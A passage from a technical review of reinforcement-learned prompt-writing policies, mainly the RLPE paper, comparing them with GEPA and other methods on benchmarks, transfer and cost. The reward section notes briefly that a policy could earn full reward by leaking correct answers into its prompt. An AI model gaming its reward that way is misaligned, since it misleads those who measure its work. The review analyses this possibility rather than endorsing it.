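The Web of Lies prompt gained more specific information. Its final version tells Flash to find a person whose honesty is known, then look for a statement about that person and two others who are linked. In one example, Ryan says that exactly one of Dallas, Marlon and Disha tells the truth. Dallas is known to be truthful, and Marlon and Disha accuse each other of lying, so exactly one of those two is truthful. That makes two truthful people, so Ryan must be lying.

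This logic is sound, but it also describes how many of the puzzles are built. The policy could learn the pattern from solved examples and rewards, and the names in the prompt look as if they come from such examples. The final prompt leaves out "unknown" as a possible answer, though earlier versions allowed it. Kazemi and colleagues included puzzles in which some people's honesty can't be determined, so this specialised prompt might do worse on a different mix of puzzles.

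The tool-use prompts changed less than Sayana and colleagues suggest. They say the retail policy discovered the need to collect all of a customer's item changes into one list, because the relevant tool works only once per order, but the retail prompt at step 0 already includes this instruction. The airline prompt at step 0 also includes the instruction to upgrade a basic economy ticket in one call and change the flights in another. The retail policy did extend a detailed procedure for exchanges to cancellations, returns and other requests, and the airline policy moved the key steps to the top of its prompt and added descriptions of the tools.

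All these tasks suit a fixed prompt because the same procedure works for nearly every question. *p1* (2026) reports much weaker results on more varied reasoning questions, where both GEPA and reinforcement learning on the full training set scored close to the unaided model. Training on a small selection of the questions did better, although training on a single question improved the reward without helping on new questions. On IFBench, a test of following instructions, the small selection did worse than the full set.

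## RLPE: writing a reusable prompt from ten worked attempts

In October 2026, Rahul Singhal, Karime Maamari and Pradyumna Tambwekar released *RLPE* (reinforcement learned prompt engineering), whose policy reads ten of the task model's attempts, infers what went wrong, and writes a single prompt that is used for every question in the benchmark. Google's policy, by contrast, was given a third model's critiques of the task model's mistakes. Singhal, Maamari and Tambwekar work for Distyl, whose projects include software that automatically searches for better prompts. They therefore have a commercial interest in the subject, though they report several results that count against their method.

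The policy is Qwen3.5-9B, an open model with 9 billion weights, and the task model is OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. The policy is smaller but not clearly weaker. The task model has 20.9 billion weights but uses only 3.6 billion of them for any one token, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, Qwen lists 81.7% for the policy's starting model and 71.5% for gpt-oss-20b at its highest reasoning setting. Singhal and colleagues ran gpt-oss-20b at its lowest setting, where OpenAI measured 56.8%.

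### What the policy reads and writes

Each attempt, which Singhal and colleagues call a trace, contains the question, the task model's internal reasoning, its final reply, a verdict of right or wrong, and the correct answer. In one published trace, the puzzle is to make 24 from 2, 2, 13 and 7, and the task model solves it by adding them up. In a failed trace, the policy can look for the point where the task model copied a grid wrongly, applied a rule backwards or gave up.

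The policy's standing instructions describe how the grader finds the answer in a reply. They tell the policy to diagnose what is lowering accuracy across the ten traces and to write a prompt that fixes as much of it as possible. The prompt consists of general instructions and a template for the user's message, with a placeholder for each question. Two of the three training benchmarks mix many kinds of problem, and for those the instructions warn against writing for only one kind.

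Singhal and colleagues say the method works with commercial services because it needs only query access to the task model. But if a service hides its model's reasoning, the policy would have less to diagnose.

### The reward

If T stands for the ten traces, the policy writes a prompt z with probability π(z | T), and training maximises

J(θ) = E[ R(z) ], where z ∼ π(z | T)

R(z) = (number of the same ten questions answered correctly with z) / 10

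A prompt in the wrong format, such as one without the placeholder, gets −0.1. If the task model originally answered three of the ten questions correctly, a prompt that raises this to six gets 0.6. A correctly formatted prompt with which the model fails every question gets 0.

A policy could get the full reward by listing the correct answers in its prompt, because the traces include those answers and the prompt is scored on the same ten questions. Such answer leakage can't explain the test results, because the test questions are different. The one trained prompt that Singhal and colleagues publish contains only general instructions.

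### Keeping the questions that respond to prompts

As in the earlier systems, the policy learns nothing from questions that the task model always solves or always fails. If eight of the ten questions are like that, the best possible prompt scores at most 0.2 higher than the worst.

Singhal and colleagues therefore filtered the training questions. They gathered a few prompts that had done well in preliminary experiments and a few that had done badly, including the plain baseline prompt. They ran the questions five or six times with each set and kept a question q only if

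p_high(q) > p_low(q)

where the two values are the fractions of correct answers with the good and the poor prompts. A question that the task model solves in four of five runs with the good prompts and one of five with the poor ones stays in. A question that it solves every time with both goes out, because the fractions tie. The filter left about 1,000 training questions for each benchmark, and Singhal and colleagues did not apply it to the validation or test questions.

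Five runs is a small sample. If the task model has a 50% chance of solving a question regardless of the prompt, the question still passes the filter 38% of the time by luck. The filter is good at removing hopeless and trivial questions, but much worse at removing those whose outcome is random.

The analysis in *p1* helps explain why filtering matters. Suppose a trainer tests N prompts on one question, with M answers for each prompt, and prompt n leads to a correct answer with probability p_n. The expected variance of the measured scores is

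(N − 1)/N² · Σ p_n(1 − p_n)/M + 1/N · Σ (p_n − p̄)²

where p̄ is the average of the probabilities. The first term comes from luck in the task model's answers, and the second from real differences between prompts. For two prompts with success rates of 0.5 and 0.6 and ten answers each, luck contributes 0.012 and the real difference 0.0025, so the trainer would mostly be rewarding luck. With 100 answers each, luck contributes only 0.0012.

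Testing prompts on more questions also averages out the luck, but it can average out real differences between them. If one prompt helps with half the questions and another helps with the other half, their overall scores are the same. *p1* reports this cancellation on AIME mathematics competition problems, whereas on IFBench a prompt that helped with one question tended to help with others.

*p1* selects its questions by testing each one with 16 prompts and 128 answers per prompt, then subtracting the estimated contribution of luck. It trains on as few as two questions. The RLPE filter is much cruder, but it usefully drops questions on which the poor prompts did better. The same prompts tend to do well on the remaining questions, which should reduce the cancellation.

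### Results against frontier models and prompt search

Singhal and colleagues trained a separate policy for each of three benchmarks. Enigmata contains logic puzzles, including ciphers, grids and path-finding. BIG-Bench Extra Hard is also the source of Sayana and colleagues' reasoning tasks. PlanBench problems require a sequence of moves that rearranges stacks of blocks.

Each prompt writer received ten batches of ten traces and wrote one prompt per batch. Each writer's score was the average accuracy of its ten prompts on a test set of 565 to 678 questions. The main comparison models were OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, two frontier models with system cards from July 2026.

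| Benchmark | Trained policy | Frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| Enigmata | 0.516 | 0.448 (GPT-5.6 Sol) |
| BIG-Bench Extra Hard | 0.275 | 0.230 (GPT-5.6 Sol) |
| PlanBench | 0.466 | 0.581 (Claude Opus 5) |

On Enigmata, the trained policy's prompts improved on the baseline by 16.8 points, which implies a baseline score of about 0.348 and a gain of about 10 points for GPT-5.6 Sol's prompts. If the two models' prompts had been tested on separate sets of questions, the standard error of the difference would be about 3.0 points on Enigmata and 2.4 on BIG-Bench Extra Hard. The true errors should be smaller, because the prompts were tested on the same questions and each score averages ten prompts, so both leads are probably real.

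The comparison favoured the policy, however, because it had been trained on about a thousand questions with this particular task model, while the frontier models had only the ten traces. The result shows that training with a task model can outweigh a large difference in general ability, but it doesn't show that the 9-billion-weight model would write better prompts than a frontier model for a task model new to both.

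Prompt search is a fairer comparison because it also learns from trying prompts on the task model. Singhal and colleagues tested *GEPA* and TextGrad, a method that uses written criticism in place of a gradient. Both used a frontier model to propose changes and the same filtered training questions, and both returned the prompt with the highest validation score. The trained policy beat both on Enigmata and BIG-Bench Extra Hard, even though its score is an average over ten prompts with no selection among them.

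### PlanBench and the shortest plan

Singhal and colleagues changed the PlanBench comparison after training the policy on a version of the task that accepts any valid plan. They had noticed that the frontier models often wrote prompts telling the task model to take a shortcut by putting every block on the table and rebuilding the stacks from there. One prompt includes the words "extra moves cost nothing".

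Suppose block A is on B, B is on C, and the goal is to have A on D. The shortest plan takes two moves, lifting A off B and stacking it on D. A model that first clears everything onto the table needs six. Both plans are valid, but the longer one requires hardly any reasoning about which blocks can stay where they are.

For the final evaluation, Singhal and colleagues switched to PlanBench's optimal-planning task, which accepts only a plan of the shortest possible length. Each writer got new traces from this version. The change lowered scores by 20.3 points for Claude Opus 5, 23.0 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 15.9 for the trained policy. Based on these figures, the policy would have scored about 0.63 on the original task and Claude Opus 5 about 0.78.

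Changing a test after seeing how rivals succeed at it is questionable, and here it narrowed the policy's deficit from about 16 points to 11.5. But Singhal and colleagues publish both sets of results, and the policy loses in both. The frontier models' shortcut was also a legitimate discovery about the original task. The policy had not found it in training, even though using it would have increased its reward.

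PlanBench also differs from the other benchmarks in that the task model gets the rules for moving blocks only if the prompt includes them. Singhal and colleagues consider the puzzles basically impossible without these rules. The policy receives the rules alongside the traces and has to learn to include them in the prompt. Some of the improvement from training on this benchmark may come from learning this alone, because leaving out the rules would be enough to ruin a prompt.

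### Revising an existing prompt

Singhal and colleagues also tested whether the policy could improve a prompt already in use, a task it had not been trained on. In one experiment, each model revised the same prompt after reading ten traces produced with it. On BIG-Bench Extra Hard, the trained policy's revisions gained 4.7 points, compared with 4.4 for GPT-5.6 Sol, 4.2 for Claude Opus 5 and 1.3 for the untrained Qwen3.5-9B.

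In their discussion, Singhal and colleagues write that the trained policy improved the same prompt three times as much as either frontier model did. That can't be true of BIG-Bench Extra Hard, where the three gains are within half a point of one another. The comparison with the untrained policy is more informative there, because the two policies differ only in training.

When each writer revised its own prompts in a second experiment, nearly all the gains were below 3 points. The exception was the untrained policy on PlanBench, whose weak first prompts left room for a gain of about 9 points. Most writers' first drafts apparently already included nearly everything they could learn from ten traces.

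### An unfamiliar benchmark

No policy was trained on JustLogic, a benchmark in which the model reads a paragraph of premises and decides whether a statement is true, false or uncertain. The table gives the share of 560 questions answered correctly and, where there were ten prompts, the standard error across them.

| Prompt writer | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Baseline prompt | 0.484 |
| Untrained policy | 0.500 ± 0.009 |
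| Policy trained on BIG-Bench Extra Hard | 0.530 ± 0.016 |
| Policy trained on PlanBench | 0.541 ± 0.010 |
| Policy trained on Enigmata | 0.544 ± 0.010 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.554 ± 0.012 |
| TextGrad | 0.584 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.596 ± 0.006 |
| GEPA | 0.655 |

Two of the trained policies beat the untrained one by about three standard errors. The third, trained on BIG-Bench Extra Hard, leads by only 1.6 standard errors, which could be chance. A policy trained only on stacking blocks did as well as one trained on a wide range of puzzles, so whatever the three learned that helps with JustLogic can't be knowledge of a particular kind of problem.

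GEPA improved on the baseline by about three times as much as the best trained policy did. It had 4,900 JustLogic questions to search with and 490 more for choosing among prompts, while each trained policy wrote its prompts from ten traces at a time. The experiment therefore compares a general prompt-writing skill with a search on the task itself that had plenty of labelled questions. But GPT-5.6 Sol had no more data than the policies, and its prompts gained nearly twice as much as theirs.

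### Other task models

For the transfer test, the policy trained on Enigmata wrote prompts for five task models it had never worked with. It read new traces from each model, so it could adapt its prompts to that model's mistakes. This should be an easier test than reusing a finished prompt, as Sayana and colleagues did.

| Task model | Average change on Enigmata (points) |
|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b (used in training) | +16.8 |
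| gpt-oss-120b | +12.3 |
| GPT-5 Nano | +1.2 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | −1.7 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | −2.7 |
| Gemma 4 26B | −3.4 |

The skill transferred well to only one of the five models, a larger one from the same family as the model used in training. Three of the other four did worse with the policy's prompts than with the question alone. The abstract says the policy improves task models from entirely different families, which is true of GPT-5 Nano on average but of Gemma only with the best of its ten prompts.

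The best prompt for GPT-5 Nano gained 8.5 points, and the best for Gemma gained 2.8. Singhal and colleagues picked these prompts by their test scores, which inflates the gains. But sampling noise can't fully explain why the best prompts beat the average. If all ten prompts were equally good, the top score would be at most about 3 points above the average by chance, and the actual gaps are 7.3 and 6.2 points. The prompts therefore differed in quality, and someone with a validation set could test all ten and would probably find one worth using.

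Optimised prompts often transfer unevenly. *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026) reports that a prompt's advantage on one benchmark often disappears on another, and that changing the model doesn't remove the problem. In *Beyond the Answer* (2026), DeepSeek-V3.2 answered every algebra question correctly using a GEPA prompt that had been optimised with it. Hand-written prompts did better than that prompt on algebra with GLM 5, and on both algebra and science with Claude Sonnet 4.6. The reported percentages are consistent with tests of only 36 questions, so the individual differences are uncertain. The tax advisor that Asawa and colleagues trained did transfer to a frontier model, but it wrote separate advice for each tax return.

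### Do the prompts mostly buy longer reasoning?

Several details of the experiment suggest that the prompts produce gains simply by getting a model on its lowest reasoning setting to reason for longer.

OpenAI trained the gpt-oss models to reason briefly or at length depending on a phrase in the system prompt, such as "Reasoning: low". On AIME 2024, gpt-oss-20b scores 42.1% at low effort, 80.0% at medium and 92.1% at high. The model has the ability to solve the harder problems at every setting, and changing one word in the prompt lets it use much of that ability.

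Singhal and colleagues also chose their training benchmarks for this sensitivity. They ran gpt-oss-20b with the baseline prompts at different effort settings and selected benchmarks where more effort raised accuracy by roughly 10 to 15 points or more. The policy's 16.8-point gain on Enigmata is about what a higher effort setting might have produced.

The published prompt, which came from training on BIG-Bench Extra Hard, reads much like a request for more effort. It tells the model not to use words such as "probably" and "maybe", not to stop and guess, and not to lower its effort when a problem looks complex. The model must also write out every intermediate step and finish with a check. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) includes a "max reasoning effort" condition with a similar prompt, which tells the model to write out its entire deliberation and leave no assumption unchecked. The best prompt in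 *p1*, which raised Qwen3-4B's score on AIME 2025 from 47.0% to 54.0%, includes the instruction "Do not skip steps" and asks for dead ends and backtracking.

The policy's standing instructions encouraged it to write this way by suggesting that it look at whether the task model "worked the problem or gave up". The filter may have encouraged this too, because it kept the questions that previously successful prompts had helped with. If those prompts worked by lengthening the reasoning, the training set would contain many questions that longer reasoning solves.

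This explanation would also fit the transfer results. The two gpt-oss models share the same training and effort settings, so an instruction that lengthens one model's reasoning would probably lengthen the other's. A model that already reasons at length has less to gain from the instruction and may lose accuracy by reasoning for too long. *How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?* (2026) reports that plain instructions to explain and check each step made Qwen2.5-7B's answers longer, and that the model made the fewest errors on two mathematics benchmarks when its answers were of intermediate length.

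Prompts can also raise accuracy while shortening the output. In *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps*, Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues (2026) ran GEPA with two reasoning models and tested the resulting prompts on 250 problems from MATH-500. DeepSeek V4 Flash improved from 85.2% to 90.8% while its average output fell from 1,104 tokens to 727. Qwen3.8-27B improved from 82.8% to 90.4%, also with less output. Giummarra and colleagues attribute DeepSeek's gain mainly to answer format. The GEPA prompt requires exact values and a box containing only the final answer. With this prompt, the grader could read 9 more answers, and 14 more were correct. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require linking facts, GEPA improved neither model.

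Both of those models ran with reasoning on and no instruction to keep it short, so they had less to gain from longer reasoning than gpt-oss-20b, which ran at low effort. The experiment raises the possibility that formatting accounts for some of the RLPE gains. On Enigmata, the baseline prompt is only the question, while the policy has the information that the grader usually reads the last code block in the reply and can include this in the prompt it writes. On BIG-Bench Extra Hard, the baseline prompt already includes an instruction to write the required final line, which leaves less room for improvement from formatting.

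The appendices don't show how much of the gain comes from longer reasoning. They plot accuracy against output length at each effort setting, but only for the baseline prompts. Singhal and colleagues give no output lengths for the trained prompts and no test scores for the baseline at medium or high effort. Longer reasoning probably accounts for much of the gain on Enigmata and BIG-Bench Extra Hard, given how the benchmarks were chosen and the instructions in the sample prompt. It is a weaker explanation for PlanBench, where a prompt also has to supply the rules and a good procedure helps a lot.

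Adding the trained prompts to the existing plot would test the explanation. If they fell on the baseline's curve, the accuracy gain would be what the extra tokens normally produce, and a user could get the same result by changing "low" to "medium". If they fell above it, the prompts would be helping the task model use its tokens better. Running the same test questions with a single handwritten instruction never to guess or stop early would show how much of the gain required a trained policy.

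## What training costs in calls to the frozen model

Every reward in these systems requires at least one answer from the task model, so the number of answers roughly measures the resources training uses. Asawa and colleagues give a total for a typical training run. The other three totals in the table come from multiplying the settings in each paper.

| System and task | Task model | Calculation | Calls |
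|---|---|---|---|
| RLPrompt, film reviews (SST-2) | RoBERTa-large, run locally | 12,000 steps × 16 prompts × 32 examples | 6,144,000 (derived) |
| Directional Stimulus Prompting, news summaries | ChatGPT | 51,000 hints × 4 summaries | 204,000 (derived) |
| RLPE, one benchmark | gpt-oss-20b | 12,800 prompts × 10 questions | 128,000 (derived) |
| Advisor Models, typical task | A commercial model | 200 questions × 20 passes × 8 pieces of advice | 32,000 |

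These totals leave out validation, abandoned runs and preparation. For *RLPE*, preparation included filtering the training questions by running each one 10 to 12 times. If the roughly 1,000 questions kept were half of the original set, filtering took another 20,000 to 24,000 calls.

For Directional Stimulus Prompting, Li and colleagues averaged the reward over four summaries for each hint to reduce noise, so three quarters of the calls went to noise reduction. Asawa and colleagues considered doing the same for their advice but found it too expensive. Li and colleagues economised by training on no more than 4,000 articles, but that saves little by itself because the number of calls depends on how many hints the policy writes. If T5 wrote 51,000 hints, the number of calls would be the same whether it wrote about 13 for each of 4,000 articles or 51 for each of 1,000.

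### Why the totals are not comparable

The calls differ greatly in size. In RLPrompt, each call is one pass over a short sentence, and Deng and colleagues ran more than 400 calls a second on one graphics card. In Directional Stimulus Prompting, ChatGPT has to read a news article and three worked examples, then write a summary.

When the frozen model acts as an agent, computing one reward can take many calls. Asawa and colleagues trained their coding advisor on 56 issues for 30 passes. If they again sampled eight times per issue, the agent made 13,440 attempts. At 14 to 19 actions each, those attempts took roughly 190,000 to 260,000 calls, several times the total for their typical task.

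The runs also produce different things, since RLPrompt's six million calls yield a five-token prompt, while RLPE's 128,000 yield a policy that can write prompts for other tasks. Each total is the budget the researchers chose, which may be well above the minimum. The review-length advisor needed only five passes through its 450 training examples with eight samples each, or 18,000 calls.

### The price of a run

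In late November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra cost $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, according to OpenAI's *Flagship models* price list. At those rates, a call with 2,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens costs 1.6 cents for input and 4 cents for output, or 5.6 cents in total. The table gives the price of 32,000 such calls with three models. The rates for GPT-6 Luna come from another OpenAI price list.

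| Task model | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens | 32,000 calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $8.00 | $40.00 | $1,792 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | $2.00 | $10.00 | $448 |
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 | $0.50 | $22 |

The Astra figure is close to Asawa and colleagues' estimate of "thousands of dollars" for training with a frontier model. The cost depends heavily on output length. If the model generates 10,000 reasoning tokens before its 1,000-token answer, the same run costs about $14,600.

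RLPrompt shows that the number of calls is a poor guide to the price. A film-review sentence with a prompt might use 30 input tokens and one output token, which would cost $0.00028 at Astra's rates. Six million of those calls would cost about $1,720, slightly less than the 32,000 longer calls.

These are only the task model's fees. Asawa and colleagues also used a machine with eight H100 processors to train the advisor.

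OpenAI gives a 40% discount on requests that can wait up to eight hours, but reinforcement learning can hardly use it, because each round of training must have its rewards before the next can start. Asawa and colleagues process 16 questions per round, so 20 passes through 200 questions take 250 rounds. If every round took the full eight hours, training would last 83 days.

### GEPA, the main alternative

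Prompt search also tests prompts on the task model, but it doesn't train any weights. GEPA, short for Genetic-Pareto, is the search method that developers of prompt policies most often compare theirs with. It works as follows:

1. Split the labelled questions into a feedback set and a validation set, and score the starting prompt on every validation question.
2. Choose a prompt from the pool to revise.
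3. Run the task model with this prompt on a few feedback questions, and record its reasoning, its answers, the scores and any written feedback, such as a compiler's error message.
4. Have a language model read these records, work out what went wrong and write a revised prompt.
5. Try the revised prompt on the same few questions. If the score hasn't improved, discard it. If it has, score it on the whole validation set and add it to the pool.
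6. Return to step 2 until the budget runs out, then keep the prompt with the best validation average.

The choice in step 2 preserves prompts that are good at different things. In this example, 1 is a correct answer and 0 a wrong one:

| Prompt | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Question 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 75% |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| C | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 25% |

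GEPA drops prompt C because A does at least as well on every question and better on some. A has the top score, alone or tied, on three questions and B on two, so GEPA revises A with probability 3/5 and B with probability 2/5. A method that always revised the prompt with the best average would never return to B, although only B solves question 4. *GEPA* reports an average gain across four benchmarks of 12.4 points with this rule and 6.1 points when the search always revised the best prompt.

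Step 5 saves calls by rejecting bad revisions early. With three feedback questions and 100 validation questions, a rejected revision takes six runs of the task model and an accepted one takes 106, so GEPA uses most of its runs for validation. In the published experiments, it needed only 79 to 737 runs on training questions to reach its best results.

### GEPA against reinforcement learning

The GEPA paper compares GEPA with GRPO on six benchmarks, using the open model Qwen3-8B. It measures the computation each method uses in rollouts. A rollout is one complete run of a system on one question and can include several model calls. GRPO had 24,000 rollouts on each benchmark.

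| Benchmark | Before | GRPO | GEPA | GEPA's rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (linked facts) | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 | 6,871 |
| IFBench (following instructions) | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 | 3,593 |
| HoVer (checking claims) | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 | 7,051 |
| PUPA (protecting private data) | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 | 2,426 |
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 | 1,839 |
| LiveBench-Math (mathematics) | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 | 1,839 |

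GEPA did better on five of the six benchmarks and averaged 54.9, compared with 48.9 for GRPO. The paper's headline figure of up to 35 times fewer rollouts comes from IFBench, where GEPA found its best prompt after 678 rollouts. Over its full runs, GEPA used between 3.4 and 13 times fewer rollouts than GRPO.

However, GRPO trained the weights of Qwen3-8B, the model that did the task. The experiment didn't include a prompt policy, so it doesn't show whether GEPA would beat one. A prompt policy might have done better than GRPO on HotpotQA, because it could also discover the instruction in GEPA's prompt to search for whatever the first documents left out. On AIME 2025, GRPO probably won by improving the model's own mathematical ability, which a prompt policy can't do.

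The budget was also small for reinforcement learning. According to the researchers, recent GRPO projects use up to hundreds of thousands of rollouts. The results are good evidence for prompt search when only a few thousand rollouts are possible, but weaker evidence about larger budgets.

### Comparisons by developers of prompt policies

Asawa and colleagues gave GEPA as many reward evaluations as their advisor used. For Kalamang translation, that would be 32,000, more than four times the highest number in the GEPA paper. GEPA scored 33.0 on that task, level with GPT-4o mini alone, while the advisor scored 45.8. On taxes, GEPA scored 58.4% and the advisor 76.8%.

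Careless use of GEPA is an unlikely explanation, since the two papers share two authors and Asawa and colleagues checked their setup for the preference tasks with GEPA's developers. But an equal number of rewards doesn't guarantee equally useful feedback. GEPA learns mainly from written explanations, while the hidden-preference tasks are designed to be learned from scores alone. If GEPA received only a number for each review, it couldn't use its main advantage.

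The tax result is odd, because GPT-4.1 mini scored 64.8% without any help. A search that can keep its starting prompt shouldn't normally end with a worse one. GEPA may have started from the three-step arrangement, which scored only 52.0% with the untrained advisor. Chance could also explain much of the gap, since there were only 25 test problems.

Other comparisons don't match the budgets. In *RLPE*, GEPA ran at its "heavy" setting and beat the trained policy by 0.508 to 0.466 on PlanBench, one of the three training benchmarks. Sayana and colleagues report that their policy is more sample-efficient than GEPA, but their figures for training steps compare only the policy with and without its buffer of critiques. The number of calls per step also varies. A step that tests four prompts on 20 questions each takes 80 calls to the task model, plus the critic's calls.

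A trained policy could still save calls if it worked on many tasks. GEPA averaged 3,936 rollouts per benchmark and has to start again for each new one. The RLPE policy needs only ten attempts at a new task before it writes a prompt. If each rollout is one call, the policy would have used fewer calls in total than GEPA after 33 tasks, even counting the 128,000 calls used in training. But this assumes the policy's prompts are as good as GEPA's, and on JustLogic, the one benchmark that no policy had trained on, they were clearly worse.

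### Training with a cheaper model

The simplest way to reduce the cost is to train with a cheaper task model. At the prices above, GPT-6 Luna costs one eightieth as much as GPT-6.2 Astra. Asawa and colleagues trained this way because they couldn't afford to train with frontier models. They expect training with the frontier model itself would work better, but they did not measure the difference.

*GEPA* does provide such a measurement for prompt search. Prompts found using Qwen3-8B raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average score by 9.0 points, compared with 12.2 for prompts found using GPT-4.1 Mini itself, so the cheaper search delivered about three quarters of the gain. On HoVer, the prompts from Qwen3-8B were better by three points.

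Trained policies have a less consistent record, since the RLPE policy's prompts lowered the average scores of three of the five new task models. A user can check for such a drop by testing ten prompts on 100 questions each, which takes 1,000 calls, or $56 with Astra at the call length assumed above.

### Learning from logged results

In *Query-Dependent Prompt Evaluation and Optimization with Offline Inverse RL*, Sun, Hüyük and van der Schaar (2023) introduce Prompt-OIRL, which avoids new calls to the frozen model by learning from records of earlier ones. Researchers produce these records when they test several prompts on a public dataset and note which prompt worked on which question. Prompt-OIRL uses the records in three steps.

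The first step is to collect the records, each with a question x, a prompt z and a result r, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The second is to train a small model to estimate the probability q that the prompt will lead to a correct answer. It does this by minimising

L = −[ r · log q + (1 − r) · log(1 − q) ]

If the model predicts a 0.8 probability that the answer is right, the loss is 0.22 when it is right and 1.61 when it is wrong, so the loss is largest for confident mistakes. Sun and colleagues use XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, and give it numerical representations of the question and prompt. They found this type of model significantly better than neural networks for this task.

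In the third step, a general-purpose language model writes several candidate prompts for a new question, and the reward model picks the one with the highest estimate. The task model runs only once, to answer the question.

Sun and colleagues tested the method on arithmetic problems with three task models, including GPT-3.5-turbo. They estimated that testing one prompt on 10,000 questions with that model costs about $1, so a million calls would cost about $100. The saving matters much more with GPT-6.2 Astra, where 10,000 calls of the length assumed above cost $560. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) recommends the method when the cost of interacting with the model is the bottleneck.

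The records can be created from scratch. Running six prompts on 5,000 questions takes 30,000 calls, about as many as training an advisor, but no call depends on the result of another, so they can all be sent at once at the discounted rate for slow requests. The results can then be reused in any number of later experiments.

The reward model is trained only on the records, so if they cover six prompts, it has little basis for scoring a seventh that works differently. Choosing the candidate with the highest estimate also favours prompts whose estimates are too high. Reinforcement learning on live results corrects such errors, because a prompt that looks good but fails gets a low reward. The records are also specific to one task model, so a new model may require new ones.

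### Running costs

After training, a per-task prompt adds only its own length to each query. A per-question policy has to read the query and write a hint before the task model can start, which adds a model call and a delay. At 100 tokens a second, a 150-token hint takes 1.5 seconds. A policy that writes one prompt per task can take much longer, because it runs only once. *RLPE* allows up to 32,768 tokens, which would take more than five minutes at the same speed.

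The difference in price is smaller than one might expect and depends on caching. OpenAI charges $0.40 instead of $8 per million tokens when Astra has recently processed the same opening text. This discount can apply to a fixed prompt but not to a hint that changes with every question. The table shows how much each arrangement adds to the $0.056 cost of a query. It assumes a fixed prompt of 1,500 tokens, a hint of 150 tokens, and a policy that costs as much per token as GPT-6 Luna.

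| Arrangement | Added cost per query |
|---|---|
| Fixed prompt, cached | $0.0006 |
| Fixed prompt, not cached | $0.0120 |
| Hint before the answer | $0.0015 |
| First attempt, advice, then revision | $0.0656 |

Without caching, a short hint costs less than a long fixed prompt. The three-step form that Asawa and colleagues used for taxes is the expensive arrangement, because the task model answers twice and reads its first attempt before making the second. A policy on rented hardware could also cost more than the table shows if there are few queries, because the rent is the same when the hardware is idle.

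Whether a per-question policy is worth paying for depends on how much accuracy it adds. Suppose it costs $1,792 to train, while finding a fixed prompt with GEPA costs $220, the price of 3,936 calls. The number of queries needed to recover the difference is

N = 1,572 / (g · v − c)

where g is the policy's gain in accuracy over the fixed prompt, v is the value of one more correct answer, and c is the extra running cost per query. Compared with a cached prompt, c is about $0.0009 for a simple hint. If a correct answer is worth $1 and the policy adds one percentage point, g · v is $0.01 and the policy breaks even after about 172,000 queries. If it adds five points, it takes 32,000. In the three-step form, c is about $0.065, so the policy never breaks even unless it adds more than 6.5 points.

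Training pays off sooner if it lets the user switch to a cheaper task model. A query costs $0.056 with GPT-6.2 Astra and $0.014 with GPT-6.2 Sol. If a trained fixed prompt made Sol as accurate as Astra, each query would save about $0.042, and a training run of 32,000 calls to Sol would pay for itself after about 10,700 queries. Sayana and colleagues' prompt for the Dyck bracket puzzles would allow such a switch, from Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 2.5 Flash.

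## Which tasks gain and where the gain comes from

The prompt policies described so far raise scores in four ways. They give the task model information it lacks, lead it to a method it can already carry out, make it reason longer, or get its answer into the format the grader requires. The last column of the table gives a way to get a similar gain without training a policy.

| Source of the gain | Where it appeared | Alternative to a trained policy |
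|---|---|---|
| Missing information | Preferred review lengths, a booking service's conventions, Kalamang | Write the information into the prompt, if somebody knows it |
| A better procedure | Bracket puzzles, shorter repairs by a coding agent | A detailed written method |
| Longer reasoning | Logic puzzles at the lowest effort setting | A higher effort setting |
| Output format | News categories, short factual answers | A clear format instruction or a more flexible grader |

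The gain is easiest to recognise when the prompt supplies information the large model lacks. No general instruction could have supplied the fact that one reader wants ten-word reviews, or that a particular booking service asks about cuisine before it recommends a restaurant. On Kalamang, Asawa and colleagues report a human expert's score of 51.6 chrF, and their advisor closed about two thirds of the gap between GPT-4o mini and the expert.

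A better procedure can help even when the task model has all the facts, as with the bracket-checking method that Google's prompting policy wrote for Gemini 2.5 Flash. A general request may not be enough to produce one. When Asawa and colleagues told the same model to fix software issues efficiently, its average number of steps didn't change detectably. An untrained advisor cut the average from 19.1 to 13.7 but lowered the share of issues resolved from 61.2% to 52.6%. The trained advisor kept most of that reduction in steps and brought the share back to 61.2%.

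The block-stacking problems in *RLPE* are harder to classify. With the baseline prompt, gpt-oss-20b solved about 5% of them, compared with 22% with the untrained policy's prompts and 47% with the trained policy's. The baseline prompt already contained the rules and a worked example, so the rules can't explain the gain over it. The remaining explanations are a better procedure, longer reasoning or both.

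Score gains that come from changes in format or length can be mistaken for gains in ability. *WMIP* (2026) tests whether models can keep track of changing quantities. With one wording, Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 0 of 30 items right because every reply hit the length limit. With a more casual wording of the same items, it got 27 right, and the limit cut off three replies. A policy rewarded on this test could seem to improve Claude's ability to track quantities when its prompts had only made the replies shorter.

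### Tasks with little or no gain

Prompt policies have added little on competition mathematics with GPT-4o mini, arithmetic with trigger phrases, film reviews with PaLM 2-S, and abstracts of scientific papers. In all of these, the input contains the information the task model needs, and the model either already succeeds or fails in a way that a few sentences of prompting can't fix.

Some tasks leave little room for improvement. *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* reports an average starting accuracy of 97% on two sets of arithmetic problems, so even a perfect prompt could add only three percentage points.

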